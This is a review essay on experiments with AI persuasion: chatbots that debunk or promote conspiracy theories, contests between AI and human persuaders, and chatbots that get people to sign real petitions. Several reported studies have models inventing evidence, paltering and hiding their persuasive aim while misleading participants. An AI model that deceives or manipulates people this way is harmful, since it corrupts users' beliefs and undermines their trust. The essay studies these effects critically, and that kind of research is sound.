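Models are trained on decades of rebuttals of older conspiracy theories, but few facts are available in the first days after a shocking event, so a method that depends on facts might fail. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, tested this with experiments that began within a week of each of two events, the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 and the killing of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. The analyses cover the 472 people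 in the Trump experiment and 1,042 in the Kirk experiment who held, or might have held, a conspiratorial view of the event.

Both events were too recent to be in the training data of the models, two versions of Google's Gemini. The researchers therefore wrote a fact base from news reports into the system prompt. It listed confirmed facts, rumours that investigators had disproved, and open questions such as the gunman's motive separately. In the Trump experiment, the model had no other source of information about the event. In the Kirk experiment, it could also search the web. Even so, it wrongly told people in 34 conversations that Kirk had not been murdered.

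Half the participants talked with this chatbot for at least five rounds. A quarter debated with a chatbot whether cats or dogs make better companions. The remaining quarter read a static list of 15 facts about the event, with citations to news organisations such as AP, Fox News and CNN.

The conversation lowered people's belief in their own theory by 7.0 points in the Trump experiment and 7.5 in the Kirk experiment compared with the debate about pets, and by 5.6 and 6.5 points compared with the list. The list itself therefore lowered belief by only about 1 point. Most people apparently either did not apply a general list of facts to their particular theory or found nothing in it that contradicted the theory. As in the political experiments, some of the chatbot's advantage may come from the length of the conversation, which averaged seven minutes.

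Drop-out somewhat weakens the result of the Trump experiment. In that experiment, 32 people quit the debunking conversation, three quit the chat about pets, and nobody quit the list. The researchers treated everyone who left as having kept their beliefs unchanged. They also computed Lee bounds, which account for uneven drop-out. Under these bounds, the chatbot's advantage over the list was no longer statistically reliable in the Trump experiment, but it held in the Kirk experiment.

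Little was known about Trump's attacker, so the model relied less on evidence than it does with older theories. It more often urged caution, recommended credible sources and asked people what would change their minds. More was known about Kirk's killing, and the model argued much as it does about older theories. The researchers did not vary these strategies at random, so nobody knows which of them worked. The researchers suggest that new beliefs may also be easier to shift because their supporters have had little time to collect evidence for them.

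The follow-ups asked about later events, so they measure whether scepticism spread to new theories, not how long the original effect lasted. Two months after the first assassination attempt, another gunman hid on Trump's property. People who had talked to the debunking chatbot had about half the odds of believing that the truth about this second incident would stay hidden from most people (odds ratio 0.48). After the Kirk experiment, the researchers asked about a mass shooting at a church in Michigan and found no effect. Belief in other popular conspiracy theories was 3.3 points lower in the debunking group, but the difference shrank to 2.3 points and was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for which participants had returned for the follow-up.

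"Correcting" a belief means something weaker here than it does for an old theory, because the motive of Trump's attacker is still unclear. The chatbot made people less sure of unsupported claims, but it did not raise their trust in the official account of the attack, perhaps because there hardly was one. It would presumably have argued just as hard against a conspiracy that later turned out to be real. Costello, Rabb and colleagues hope it would fail to persuade people in such a case if the evidence were available, but experiments in which chatbots argued for false theories give some reason to doubt that.

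### Chatbots that promote conspiracy theories

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each person named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, rated it between 25 and 75, and then talked with a chatbot randomly assigned to argue for or against it. Choosing undecided people let the researchers try to persuade the same kind of person in either direction, whereas committed believers and sceptics differ in many ways besides what they believe.

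The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o from which researchers had removed almost all safeguards. The second used the standard version, and the third used the standard version with an instruction to make only accurate claims. The fourth used four newer models from different companies. In every experiment except the third, the system prompt allowed the chatbot to invent evidence, whichever side it argued. The table shows the average change in belief from before to after the conversation.

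| Model | Participants | Chatbot told to promote the theory | Chatbot told to oppose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | 1,092 | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| GPT-4o, standard | 814 | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o, accurate claims only | 818 | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | part of 1,272 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | part of 1,272 | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | part of 1,272 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

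GPT-4o's ordinary safeguards made almost no difference. The standard version tried to promote the theory in 97% of conversations, as often as the version without those safeguards. The newer models changed people's beliefs more than GPT-4o did, though they wrote about twice as much per conversation.

In the first experiment, people rated the promoting chatbot's arguments as stronger than the opposing chatbot's (4.1 against 3.8 on a 5-point scale). They also said it gave them more new information and was more collaborative, but they considered the two equally unbiased. Trust in AI rose in both groups, by 0.52 points on a 7-point scale after promotion and 0.37 after opposition. That gap is small, and a similar one in the second experiment was not quite statistically significant. Misleading people clearly did not reduce their goodwill toward the chatbot. They may simply have liked that it agreed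 with a suspicion they already had, since everyone had picked a theory they found partly believable.

Everyone who had talked to a promoting chatbot was then told that the AI might have used false information, and talked to a second chatbot that had the full transcript and instructions to rebut each false claim. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points after this correction, to 5.8 points below its starting level. One participant began at 49% confidence that the government spreads "chemtrails" to control behaviour, rose to 99% after GPT-4o supplied invented evidence, and finished at 10% after the correction.

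These were close to ideal conditions for a correction. It came within minutes, from a chatbot that had access to exactly what the other one had said, and after a warning that the earlier conversation might have been deceptive. Outside an experiment, someone who believes a chatbot's false claims may not hear a rebuttal for months, if ever. For good ethical reasons, nobody left these people uncorrected to see how long the false belief would last, so there is no similar measurement to compare with the two-month result for corrections.

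### Does the truth have an advantage?

In the first two experiments, promoting a claim and opposing it moved average belief by similar amounts, and the small differences were not statistically significant. There was reason to expect chatbots' arguments to favour the truth, because true claims usually have more and better evidence behind them and people are generally more swayed by strong arguments than by weak ones.

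That comparison has to assume that beliefs wouldn't have changed without persuasion, because none of the four experiments had a control group that chatted about something neutral. If undecided people would have drifted down by 2 points anyway, the true effects in the first experiment would be 15.6 points for promotion and 10.1 for opposition, so promoting false beliefs would have worked better than opposing them. If they would have drifted up by 2 points, the effects would be 11.6 and 14.1. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues justify leaving out a control group by noting that people in earlier ones barely changed their minds, but the 2024 study recruited believers, who may be steadier than the undecided. The total gap between the two groups, nearly 26 points, doesn't depend on drift, and the chatbots could clearly move people towards false beliefs.

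It is also slightly unclear which of the participants' theories were false. An AI fact-checker classified 91% of them as false, 2% as true, and the rest as somewhere in between. The topics included the theory that Covid-19 came from a laboratory, and arguing against that theory is not obviously arguing for the truth.

The chatbot did produce more large shifts when it argued against people's theories. In the first experiment, 16% of people moved at least 40 points in that condition, compared with 7% when it argued for their theory. Part of this difference may come from the scale, because only people who started at 60 or below could rise by 40 points, and only people who started at 40 or above could fall by 40. The average starting point was 55, so more people probably had room for a large fall.

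The instruction to use only accurate claims had a much clearer effect. In the second experiment, 23% of the claims the promoting chatbot made in support of the theory were false, and it raised belief by an average of 11.9 points. In the third, those figures fell to 6% and 4.6 points. The chatbot arguing against the theory lowered belief about as much as before. In 15% of the conversations where the model was supposed to promote the theory, it did not argue for it at all and often ended up arguing against it. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations.

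Costello, Pelrine and colleagues attribute the weaker promotion largely to these refusals, but their figures suggest a more even split. For the overall average to be 4.6 points, the conversations in which the model complied must have raised belief by nearly 8. Weaker persuasion therefore accounts for the drop from about 12 points to 8, and refusals account for the drop from 8 to 4.6. This calculation is rough, because the model may have refused to promote the theories that were hardest to defend. The third experiment also had no preregistration of its own, and its participants were about eleven years younger on average than those in the second. The age difference probably matters little, since age did not predict how much people's beliefs changed.

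This result adds to the political experiments, in which false claims appeared to be a by-product of arguing at length and did not seem to make the arguments more persuasive. A ban on made-up claims does more to weaken the case that the Moon landings were fake than the case for a tax cut, because a tax cut has plenty of true evidence to support it. Even so, the newer models that made more false claims were not more persuasive. When promoting a theory, 41% of Claude's supporting claims were false, compared with 82% of Grok's and 89% of Gemini's, and Claude changed people's beliefs at least as much as either.

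A chatbot can also mislead people without lying. In the second experiment, the most accurate quarter of the conversations in which the chatbot promoted a belief still raised that belief by 11.5 points. The researchers call this paltering, or using true statements to create a false impression, such as by stressing a suspicious detail and leaving out its innocent explanation. A fact-checker who checks each claim separately may find few errors in such a conversation.

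Among the newer models, only OpenAI's GPT-5.2 usually resisted when told to promote a theory and allowed to invent evidence. It complied in 21% of conversations, argued against the theory in 63% and declined in 16%. People whose chatbot was told to strengthen their belief came away 14 points less convinced. GPT-5.2 therefore had something like the accuracy rule built in, although the experiment doesn't show which part of its training produced it. The other three companies' models complied in 88% to 97% of conversations under the same prompt, so advanced models do not acquire this resistance automatically.

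In the fourth experiment, participants also wrote an imaginary social media post about the theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they would be to share it. Among those whose chatbot argued against the theory, the proportion who would publish a post supporting it fell by 24 percentage points, and the proportion who would publish one against it rose by 22. Arguing for the theory had much less effect. Claude and Grok each raised the proportion who would publish a supporting post by nearly 9 points, which was not quite statistically significant, and Gemini produced no clear change. In the conversations where the model followed its instructions, arguing against the theory shifted posts about three times as much as arguing for it.

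This gap is the project's best evidence for an advantage that comes from people themselves, since opposition and promotion had changed private belief by similar amounts. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues suggest that people are more careful about what they say in public, where spreading a falsehood could damage their reputation. They also argue that a wish to please the researchers cannot explain the gap, because it would have affected belief ratings as much as posts. But a wish to look sensible might affect posts more. Someone who has just come to believe a conspiracy theory may admit it on a rating scale but hesitate to endorse it in a post that researchers will read, and would perhaps hesitate less among friends who already believe it.

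People showed little ability to detect falsehoods during the conversation. The clearest protection came from limits on what the model would do, which depend on the company that trains it and whoever writes its system prompt.

### Objections to measuring short-term change

*A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation* (Wardle, Brown and Scales, 2026) argues that this research defines success too narrowly. Most of the experiments measure persuasion as a change in a rating shortly after a chat. Communication researchers also count later effects, such as whether people keep the new belief, behave differently or change how they look for information.

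Wardle and colleagues base part of their case on transcripts from the 2024 study, especially those of people who resisted. Some dismissed the chatbot as naive or too ready to believe official sources. Others lost their temper, and one wrote, "I'm sick of talking to a pile of wires and electrical impulses." Wardle and colleagues worry that such conversations may strengthen the belief they are meant to weaken, or turn people against AI systems generally. Anger in a transcript does not show that either happened. The average drop of 20% already includes anyone whose belief grew stronger, though there could still be a small group of such people. Researchers also disagree about whether corrections commonly backfire.

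They also point out that the researchers write one paragraph of instructions and the model produces everything else, so a trial cannot control what it is testing. Because participants are randomly assigned, this limits the experiments' ability to explain an effect more than their ability to detect one. Explaining the effect requires experiments that change one feature at a time, as *Just the facts* did.

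Their most important objection is that belief ratings don't show why people changed their minds. Someone who drops a false belief may have weighed the evidence or just assumed that a computer knows best, and the rating would be the same. This objection is hard to dismiss because invented evidence moved people about as far as real evidence did in the promotion experiments. People who initially trusted AI more also moved further in whichever direction the chatbot pushed them, while frequent users of AI were harder to move. The 2024 follow-up partly addresses the complaint about short-term measurement, but it doesn't settle whether people had learned to judge evidence better. None of these experiments recorded whether anyone checked a chatbot's claims before accepting them.

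## Contests between chatbots and human persuaders

The experiments described so far mostly compare a persuasive chatbot with a neutral chat, a fixed text or another chatbot, so they don't show whether a person would have done as well. Researchers have been testing this since 2022, first with single written messages and later with live conversations.

In the written tests, neither side clearly won. In *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2025) showed Americans a message written by a layperson or by an early OpenAI model (GPT-3 or GPT-3.5). The AI messages raised support for a public smoking ban by 3.6 points, and the human messages raised it by 3.4. For an assault weapons ban, the AI messages raised support by 1.8 points and the human messages by 2.4. Neither difference was statistically significant. In the second experiment, about 94%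 of the people who read an AI message thought a human had written it.

In 2024 Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, ran a similar test with 250-word arguments on 28 less familiar topics, such as ethical rules for space exploration. Each generation of its models was more persuasive than the one before. The human arguments had the highest average score, but their lead over the best model, Claude 3 Opus, was not statistically significant. The human writers could win a bonus for being persuasive, but they were not experts, and Anthropic acknowledges that experts might have been more persuasive than both these writers and the models.

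*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants and found almost no average difference in persuasiveness between AI and humans. AI was ahead by 0.02 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.09. The studies were very different, and chance explains only about a quarter of the variation between their results. Seven of the 12 comparisons used single messages, which gave the AI no chance to reply. Five used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, and the search for studies ended in May 2025, so the result mostly describes older models.

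A further analysis suggested that models do better against people in conversation than in single messages. It also ranked GPT-3 above GPT-4, which is hard to believe. The analysis estimated five coefficients from only 12 results, so it could easily have fitted noise, as the researchers warn.

### Live debates and paid quizzes

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* reports 600 live debates involving 900 people. Software gave each participant a proposition, a side to defend and an opponent, who was either GPT-4 or another participant. The two exchanged an opening argument, a rebuttal and a conclusion over ten minutes. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate. Half the opponents received six personal details about the participant, such as age and political affiliation.

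Without those details, GPT-4 did not reliably beat human opponents. The odds that participants ended up agreeing more with their opponent were 22% higher than in debates between two people, but the 95% interval ran from 16% lower to 77% higher. With the details, the odds were 81% higher (95% interval 26% to 161%). The paper also reports this result as GPT-4 being more persuasive 64.4% of the time, excluding ties (1.81 ÷ 2.81). On the five-point scale, the advantage averaged 0.36 points.

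The original paper reported that GPT-4 with personal details also beat GPT-4 without them. *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) fixed a calculation error, and the difference was then no longer statistically significant (P = 0.07). The debates therefore show that GPT-4 with personal details beat people, but not that the details were the reason.

How much persuasion took place is also unclear. Participants had to defend a randomly assigned side, and arguing for a position can strengthen a person's belief in it. In every condition except GPT-4 with personal details, whether the opponent was human or AI, participants' opinions tended to move towards the side they had defended and away from their opponent's. A "more persuasive" opponent could therefore be one whose participants moved away less.

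Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, tested persuasion with ten-question quizzes. Each question had two possible answers, one of them correct, and the software randomly told the persuader which one to argue for. Quiz-takers and human persuaders were ordinary Prolific members. Quiz-takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money when the quiz-taker chose the answer they had argued for. Quiz-takers knew that their partner might be a person or an AI and that its advice "may or may not be helpful".

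Claude 3.5 Sonnet got quiz-takers to choose its assigned answer 67.5% of the time, compared with 59.9% for human persuaders. It was better both at helping people and at misleading them:

| Quiz-takers' partner | Correct answers when partner argued for the truth | Correct answers when partner argued for a falsehood |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82% | 55% |
| Human persuader | 78% | 62% |

People who took the quiz alone got 30% of the answers wrong. Claude's false arguments raised that share to 45%, about twice the increase that human persuaders achieved.

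In a follow-up with DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model, DeepSeek's overall lead over human persuaders was small and not statistically significant. It misled people more often than the human persuaders had (35% of attempts against 28%). This comparison is weaker because the follow-up had no human persuaders of its own, so Liu and colleagues reused those from the first study.

The models' lead over human persuaders shrank as the quiz went on. Claude began about 13 points ahead, and its lead shrank by about one point with each question, which would leave it about 4 points ahead by the tenth. DeepSeek began about 7 points ahead and lost 0.8 points per question, so its lead was roughly zero by the end. Human persuaders did not become less effective.

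Nearly all of the decline came from questions on which the model argued for the wrong answer. Liu and colleagues also looked at quiz-takers who had stayed at least 80% confident in the right answer while Claude argued against it. Those people later followed Claude's advice 60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%. The same experience with a human persuader made no difference to how often people followed the persuader's advice. People seem to have noticed that Claude was wrong and trusted it less afterwards. The drop could partly reflect people who are generally hard to persuade, but then it should have appeared with human persuaders too.

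They had many chances to do so, since the persuader argued for a falsehood on about half the questions. A persuader that misled people one time in fifty would be much harder to catch. The models' style may also have become tiresome. Liu and colleagues had a newer Claude model count repetitive phrasing and rhetoric, and it found far more in the AI conversations than in the human ones.

Liu and colleagues attribute Claude's advantage to conviction. Claude used more "maximizers", words such as "absolutely" and "completely", and persuaders who used more of them succeeded more often. In the statistical analysis, maximizers accounted for about 1.4 points of Claude's lead of roughly 8. Claude also wrote more, about 70 words per question compared with 14 for the human persuaders. The estimate for word count was larger, at 4.8 points, but too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Conviction explains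 at most a small part of the advantage, since DeepSeek used maximizers even more often than Claude and was less persuasive.

Fourteen words per question is not much of an effort, even for money. A skilled and well-prepared persuader might do far better.

### Tournament winners, debaters and canvassers

In their 2026 project, Hackenburg and colleagues looked for the best human persuaders they could find. Three of the project's four studies measured attitudes on ten British policy issues. The fourth measured donations to charity, and AI beat professionals in that study too.

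| Human persuaders | Number | Selection and preparation | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | Prolific members | 8.2 |
| Selected laypeople | 87 | Winners of a four-round persuasion tournament | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | World championship debaters, with about five practice conversations each | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | A median of about 10,000 career conversations, with a week to prepare the issues | 5.9 |

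The researchers held the tournament before the first study. It selected the laypeople who won it and gave them practice, although they learned only whether they had advanced, not how persuasive they had been. The debaters could choose their issues and research them in advance, and they competed for bonuses of £1,000. Their practice conversations took about an hour and a half in total and let them get used to the chat interface, but gave them no feedback on their persuasiveness.

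The AI persuaders were leading models from four companies, including Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. All used the information prompt from the 2025 experiments. Conversations had a median of six turns and lasted 14 minutes. In the first two studies, the AI's average effect was 13.9 points compared with a neutral chat.

Human skill made little difference. Some of the best debaters in the world outperformed random laypeople by only 3.6 points, and the AI outperformed the debaters by another 4.6. Individuals within each group also seemed to differ little. The estimated standard deviation between persuaders was about 0.7 points, so even an unusually good debater would probably have fallen well short of the AI. This conclusion rests on the narrow spread of the whole group rather than on individual scores, because the average debater held only about 18 conversations, too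 few to measure one person's ability precisely.

The canvassers, from a British fundraising firm, earned £140 an hour. They persuaded people by 6.9 points compared with a neutral chat, but the AI's effect was 5.9 points larger (95% interval 4.3 to 7.5). Their experience was in soliciting donations for charities, whereas here they had to argue about policy by typing to a stranger, so the result doesn't show that AI beats canvassers at canvassing. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that rapport and physical presence may matter more face to face, though they cite experiments in which political messages were only slightly more persuasive on video than in text.

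The AI had been told to use facts, but giving the human persuaders the same instruction would probably not have closed the gap. In 71% of the human conversations, the persuaders reported relying more on stories, the other person's values or open questions than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the ones that relied on facts, and the AI's lead over them was 6.0 points.

The contest did favour the AI in another way. The ban on pasting, meant to keep out AI text, also stopped human persuaders from pasting in their own prepared arguments, and they could not type while the other person was writing a reply. Staff in a real text-message campaign could do both. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that the ban on pasting may have slowed people down, and speed mattered a great deal.

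### Coaching people and slowing down the AI

In the second study, 43 debaters used a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI that had beaten them, review their own results and see what the AI would have written at key moments. They still lost to the AI, by 4.1 points compared with 6.0 before coaching, when each group of debaters was compared only with AI conversations from the same study. (The 4.6-point lead in the table comes from the main comparison.) Coaching may have helped a little, but the gap may also have narrowed because the keener debaters came back.

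The same study tested an AI limited to human speed and message length. Without those limits, the models replied in under a second with messages averaging 294 words. The debaters in the first study took about a minute and a half to write messages of just over 50 words. In a six-turn conversation, the AI would write nearly 1,800 words and a debater just over 300.

Delaying the AI's replies was simple, but the models followed instructions about length only loosely, and some regularly wrote too much. The team therefore reset the requested length each day so that the average would come out right by the end:

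requested length = (*E* − *p* × *M*) ÷ (1 − *p*)

Here *E* is the debaters' average message length, *M* is the model's average so far, and *p* is the share of conversations already collected. If *E* is 51 words and a model has averaged 60 words over the first half of its conversations, the researchers would ask it for (51 − 0.5 × 60) ÷ 0.5 = 42 words. In the end, the constrained AI averaged 55 words per message and 92 seconds per reply.

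With these limits, the AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Compared with the unconstrained AI, the constrained AI was 4.2 points less persuasive and the coached debaters were 4.1 points less persuasive. Before coaching, the debaters had trailed by 6.0 points, so even at human speed the AI may have had a slight edge over experts who had never received feedback. That comparison is loose because the figures come from two different studies.

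The experiment gives strong evidence that output matters, since the software randomly assigned people to the fast or the slow version of the AI. The slow version had both shorter messages and longer waits, so the experiment can't separate their effects. A model asked for 50 words also may not choose them as well as a debater who always writes that briefly. If so, the test understates how good the model's arguments are, word for word.

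### Is it the number of claims?

Hackenburg and colleagues believe the extra text persuades because it contains more claims. The unconstrained AI made about 37 fact-checkable claims per conversation and the constrained AI about 12. Across 13 groups of conversations, some with human persuaders and some with AI, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. The pattern also held among human persuaders alone.

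The researchers then tested whether AI would still be more persuasive if both sides made the same number of claims, using a regression that predicted people's final attitudes from the number of claims and whether the persuader was human. With the constrained AI excluded, humans were 0.9 points less persuasive than AI (95% interval from 3.0 less to 1.1 more). With it included, they were 1.4 points more persuasive (from 0.1 less to 3.0 more). Neither difference was statistically significant, so the number of claims could account for most or all of AI's advantage.

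People's ratings of their conversation partners fit this explanation, since constraining the AI mainly made it seem less informative. Its scores for strong arguments and for teaching people something each fell by about 12 points, while its scores for being enjoyable and for making people feel understood fell by only 6 or 7. People also found the constrained AI more human-like.

As in the 2025 experiments, though, nobody randomly varied the number of claims. A persuader who knows a subject well will tend to make more claims and also choose better ones, and in the regression the whole benefit would appear as an effect of the number. When the researchers included both claims and words in one analysis, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words. This makes it less likely that length alone is responsible, but it can't rule out other differences between conversations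 with many claims and those with few.

The benefit of extra claims also seems to diminish. In the 2025 experiments, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. At that rate, the unconstrained AI, with 37 claims, should have been 7.5 points more persuasive than the constrained AI, with 12, but the difference was 4.2 points. If the claims caused all of that difference and each doubling had the same effect, doubling the number of claims would add about 2.6 points. An AI that already makes 37 claims in a quarter of an hour would then gain little from adding a few more.

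The earlier debates don't fit this theory well. Researchers had told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage, and it did at least as well as its human opponents while writing less than they did. Those opponents were laypeople, and the shifts in opinion were small, but a model can evidently compete without writing at length. The quiz results on conviction, in turn, don't apply well to the 2026 studies, in which AI used fewer maximizers than human persuaders did and still won.

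Hackenburg and colleagues offer three possible explanations for why more claims persuade people, but their data can't separate them. Each claim might add a little to the case. A longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular person. Or people might take the number of arguments as a sign that the case must be strong, without weighing any of them. The first two are compatible with rational persuasion. The third would mean that AI wins partly by overwhelming people's judgement, which would work equally well when the case is bad.

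The accuracy results make the third possibility hard to dismiss. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones, and just as strongly associated with people's feeling that they had learned a lot. The researchers asked people whether their partner had "lied or made things up". The answers had almost no relation to the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate (*r* = 0.05, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one).

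Measurement error may partly explain that near-zero figure, since an AI system did the fact-checking and only one question measured people's suspicion. But if people had been good at spotting falsehoods, the link should still have been clearly visible. Anthropic's early test is also concerning, because the most persuasive of its four prompts overall was the one that allowed models to invent facts and sources.

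People may resist persuasion better when they know something about the subject. In the quiz experiment, many participants already had the right answer in mind, and those who stuck to it confidently then trusted the model less. The British participants heard dozens of statistics about policies that few of them could have checked from memory. The experiments didn't test whether they would have noticed a false claim about their own job or town.

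Some AI models made a smaller share of inaccurate claims than the groups of human persuaders did, while others made a far larger share. A campaign that replaced its human staff with a chatbot could therefore leave voters better or worse informed, depending on the model.

### How much of the lead lasts

In Hackenburg and colleagues' long follow-up, 2,782 participants responded after a median of ten months. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was no longer distinguishable from zero. The AI's lead had shrunk from 5.6 points to 1.5 (0.5 to 2.4).

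The AI's effect faded to about 14% of its original size, and the human persuaders' effect to about 5%. These shares are too uncertain to show that AI persuasion lasts longer, but there is no sign in them that it is more superficial. There was some reason to expect the AI's effect to fade faster, because long messages that arrive instantly leave people little time to think of objections, and psychologists have found that attitudes formed without much thought tend not to last.

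An effect of 1.9 points after ten months is small, but it came from a single 14-minute conversation about a policy. None of these studies tested whether the effects of repeated conversations add up. If they do, a chatbot has a further advantage over a canvasser, because it can talk to the same person every week at almost no cost.

### Does winning require understanding the other person?

A good human persuader is supposed to work out what the other person believes and wants, then say what will move them. This draws on what psychologists call theory of mind, the ability to explain and predict behaviour through beliefs and desires. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested whether OpenAI's reasoning model o3 could use theory of mind to plan what to tell someone, and whether it needed to do so to persuade them.

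In a game designed for one study, a persuader tries to get a persuadee to choose one of three proposals. Each proposal affects three things, such as the safety of AI models, the speed of development and public trust. The persuader knows all nine effects, but four of them are hidden from the persuadee. To win, the persuader must reveal two particular effects and keep quiet about others. Suppose the persuader wants proposal A, and the persuadee favours C and cares about both safety and speed. Revealing that A speeds up development and that C harms safety will lead the persuadee to choose A. Revealing everything would make B look best, and the persuader would lose.

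Guessing rarely works. Of the nine effects, two are needed, two are fatal and five make no difference. If a persuader reveals *n* effects at random, possibly repeating some, the chance of winning is

(7/9)ⁿ × [1 − 2 × (6/7)ⁿ + (5/7)ⁿ]

The first part is the chance of avoiding both fatal effects. The part in square brackets is the chance of then hitting both needed effects. The result is highest at six disclosures, where it is only 7.5%.

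The persuader could see what the persuadee knew and valued in half the games, and had to ask or infer it in the other half. In the first experiment, the persuadee was a program that answered questions truthfully, volunteered nothing and responded only to relevant information. In the second, people played the persuadee using values the researchers assigned them, and in the third they used their own values. The table shows how often the persuader won.

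| Persuadee | Persuadee's knowledge and values | Human persuaders | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program | hidden | 29% | 6% |
| Program | shown | 22% | 65% |
| People with assigned values | hidden | 34% | 51% |
| People with assigned values | shown | 35% | 66% |
| People with their own values | hidden | 37% | 43% |
| People with their own values | shown | 54% | 94% |

Against the program, o3 did no better than chance when it had to find out what the persuadee knew and wanted. It asked fewer questions per game than people did (4.7 compared with 6.1) and revealed about twice as many effects (5.3 versus 2.5). When it was given the persuadee's knowledge and values, it chose what to reveal far better than people did.

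That weakness hardly mattered against people. In the second experiment, when the persuadee's values were hidden, o3 averaged fewer than one question every two games, yet it won half of them. Moore and colleagues calculated that the same disclosures would have convinced the program in only 2% of those games. Human persuaders also succeeded mostly in ways that would have failed against the program.

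People were easier to persuade than the program for several reasons, not all of them weaknesses. They said what they wanted without being asked. When two options looked equally good, they may have been willing to choose the one the persuader preferred, whereas the program kept its first choice. In the second experiment, people's choices were never worse for them than the program's would have been, and in 19% of games they were better. In the third, where people could change their minds about what mattered, o3 sometimes seemed to argue about values instead of supplying missing facts. In one conversation, it argued that tight safety controls often hide problems.

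Moore and colleagues conclude that a model can persuade people without planning around their mental states. The first experiment provides the strongest support, with about 200 games for each persuader in each condition. The other two are much smaller because the researchers excluded many games in which the persuadee's first choice didn't match their assigned or stated values. The 94% figure comes from only 18 games, and o3's leads with hidden values were not statistically significant. The experiments with people therefore show that o3 could persuade them with very few questions, but not that it did so better than humans.

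Failing against the program also doesn't prove that o3 had no grasp of other minds. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that it might have struggled to plan several steps ahead, or to deal with a partner that behaves unlike any person in its training data. They tested the April 2025 version of o3 and did not test later models, which plan much better.

The game results fit well with the studies of claim density. In both, the AI supplied far more information than its human rivals, and people responded to it even when it was not tailored to them. Moore and colleagues suspect that human persuaders would have the advantage with more reflective people, who weigh each argument carefully and would be harder to win over with a general list. They have not yet tested this, and the debaters' results give some reason to doubt it, since the debaters lost to the AI despite their expert practice in building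 arguments for critical judges.

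## Experiments that measure actions as well as opinions

People can change an answer in an anonymous survey without giving anything up, but acting usually requires them to give up money, time or privacy. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) contrasts donating with the "cheap talk" of stating an attitude. What people do also depends on more than their attitudes. Fishbein and Cappella (2006) add social norms and self-efficacy, a person's confidence that they can carry out the action. In their examples, the intention to have a colonoscopy depends almost entirely on norms, while the intention to exercise depends on attitudes and self-efficacy. A chatbot that convinced people that colonoscopies are worthwhile might therefore produce few extra appointments.

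Opinions may still be a good guide to which message works best. *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes* (O'Keefe, 2021) compared results from 317 studies of 22 ways to vary a message. The messages' relative effectiveness was "strikingly similar" for attitudes, intentions and behaviour. If chatbots follow the same pattern, experiments on opinions also show which chatbots are most likely to get people to act, though not how many people will act.

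Testing this requires an action in which participants give up something of their own, and several studies don't include one. In *The Bots of Persuasion*, Genç, Niforatos and colleagues (2026) had 360 people talk with a chatbot raising money for an invented wildlife charity. Participants then split a virtual €10 between that charity and one they already preferred, so giving cost them nothing. People who talked with a pessimistic chatbot felt less affinity for the cause but tended to give it more.

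*Whale You Go Green?* (Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn, 2026) used a simulated shop in which nobody bought or received anything. People who talked with an animated character, such as a beluga whale, picked 0.4 to 0.6 more low-packaging products out of four than people who had no conversation. The conversations had no detectable effect on how much of a bonus people pledged to a climate cause. People applied the advice in the simulated shop, but this is weak evidence about what they would buy in a real one.

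### Signing real petitions

*Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) used real British petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, facial recognition and the treatment of pigs. Its two studies collected 17,950 responses from 14,779 people. Each person talked for about seven minutes with a leading model, such as Claude Opus 4.6 or Grok 4. The researchers told the model to get the person to sign one petition without revealing this aim. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic, such as recycling.

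Afterwards, everyone could sign the petition. To do so, they had to open its website, enter their name and email address, agree to receive updates from the organisation behind it and click a button. They could stop at any point, and the researchers counted only those who finished. The table shows how much more often people acted, or how much more they did, after the persuasive conversation than after the neutral one.

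| Action | Study 1 (September 2025) | Study 2 (March 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Signing the petition | +12.8 percentage points | +19.7 percentage points |
| Donating part of a bonus to the organisation | +4.9% of the bonus (£0.08) | not tested |
| Directing charity money to the organisation and not an alternative | +11.3 percentage points | +6.1 percentage points |
| Clicking up to 100 times to raise money for it | +2.3 clicks | not tested |

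The result for clicking depends on the petition on child poverty and is not statistically significant without it. The chatbot was told to ask for a signature, not money, which may partly explain the small effect on donations.

Hackenburg and colleagues reviewed earlier randomised experiments on petitions and found that their own study's effects on signing matched or exceeded many of those from face-to-face canvassing and direct messages. However, the earlier results varied widely, and the participants in their study were paid to give their attention, whereas canvassers first have to get it.

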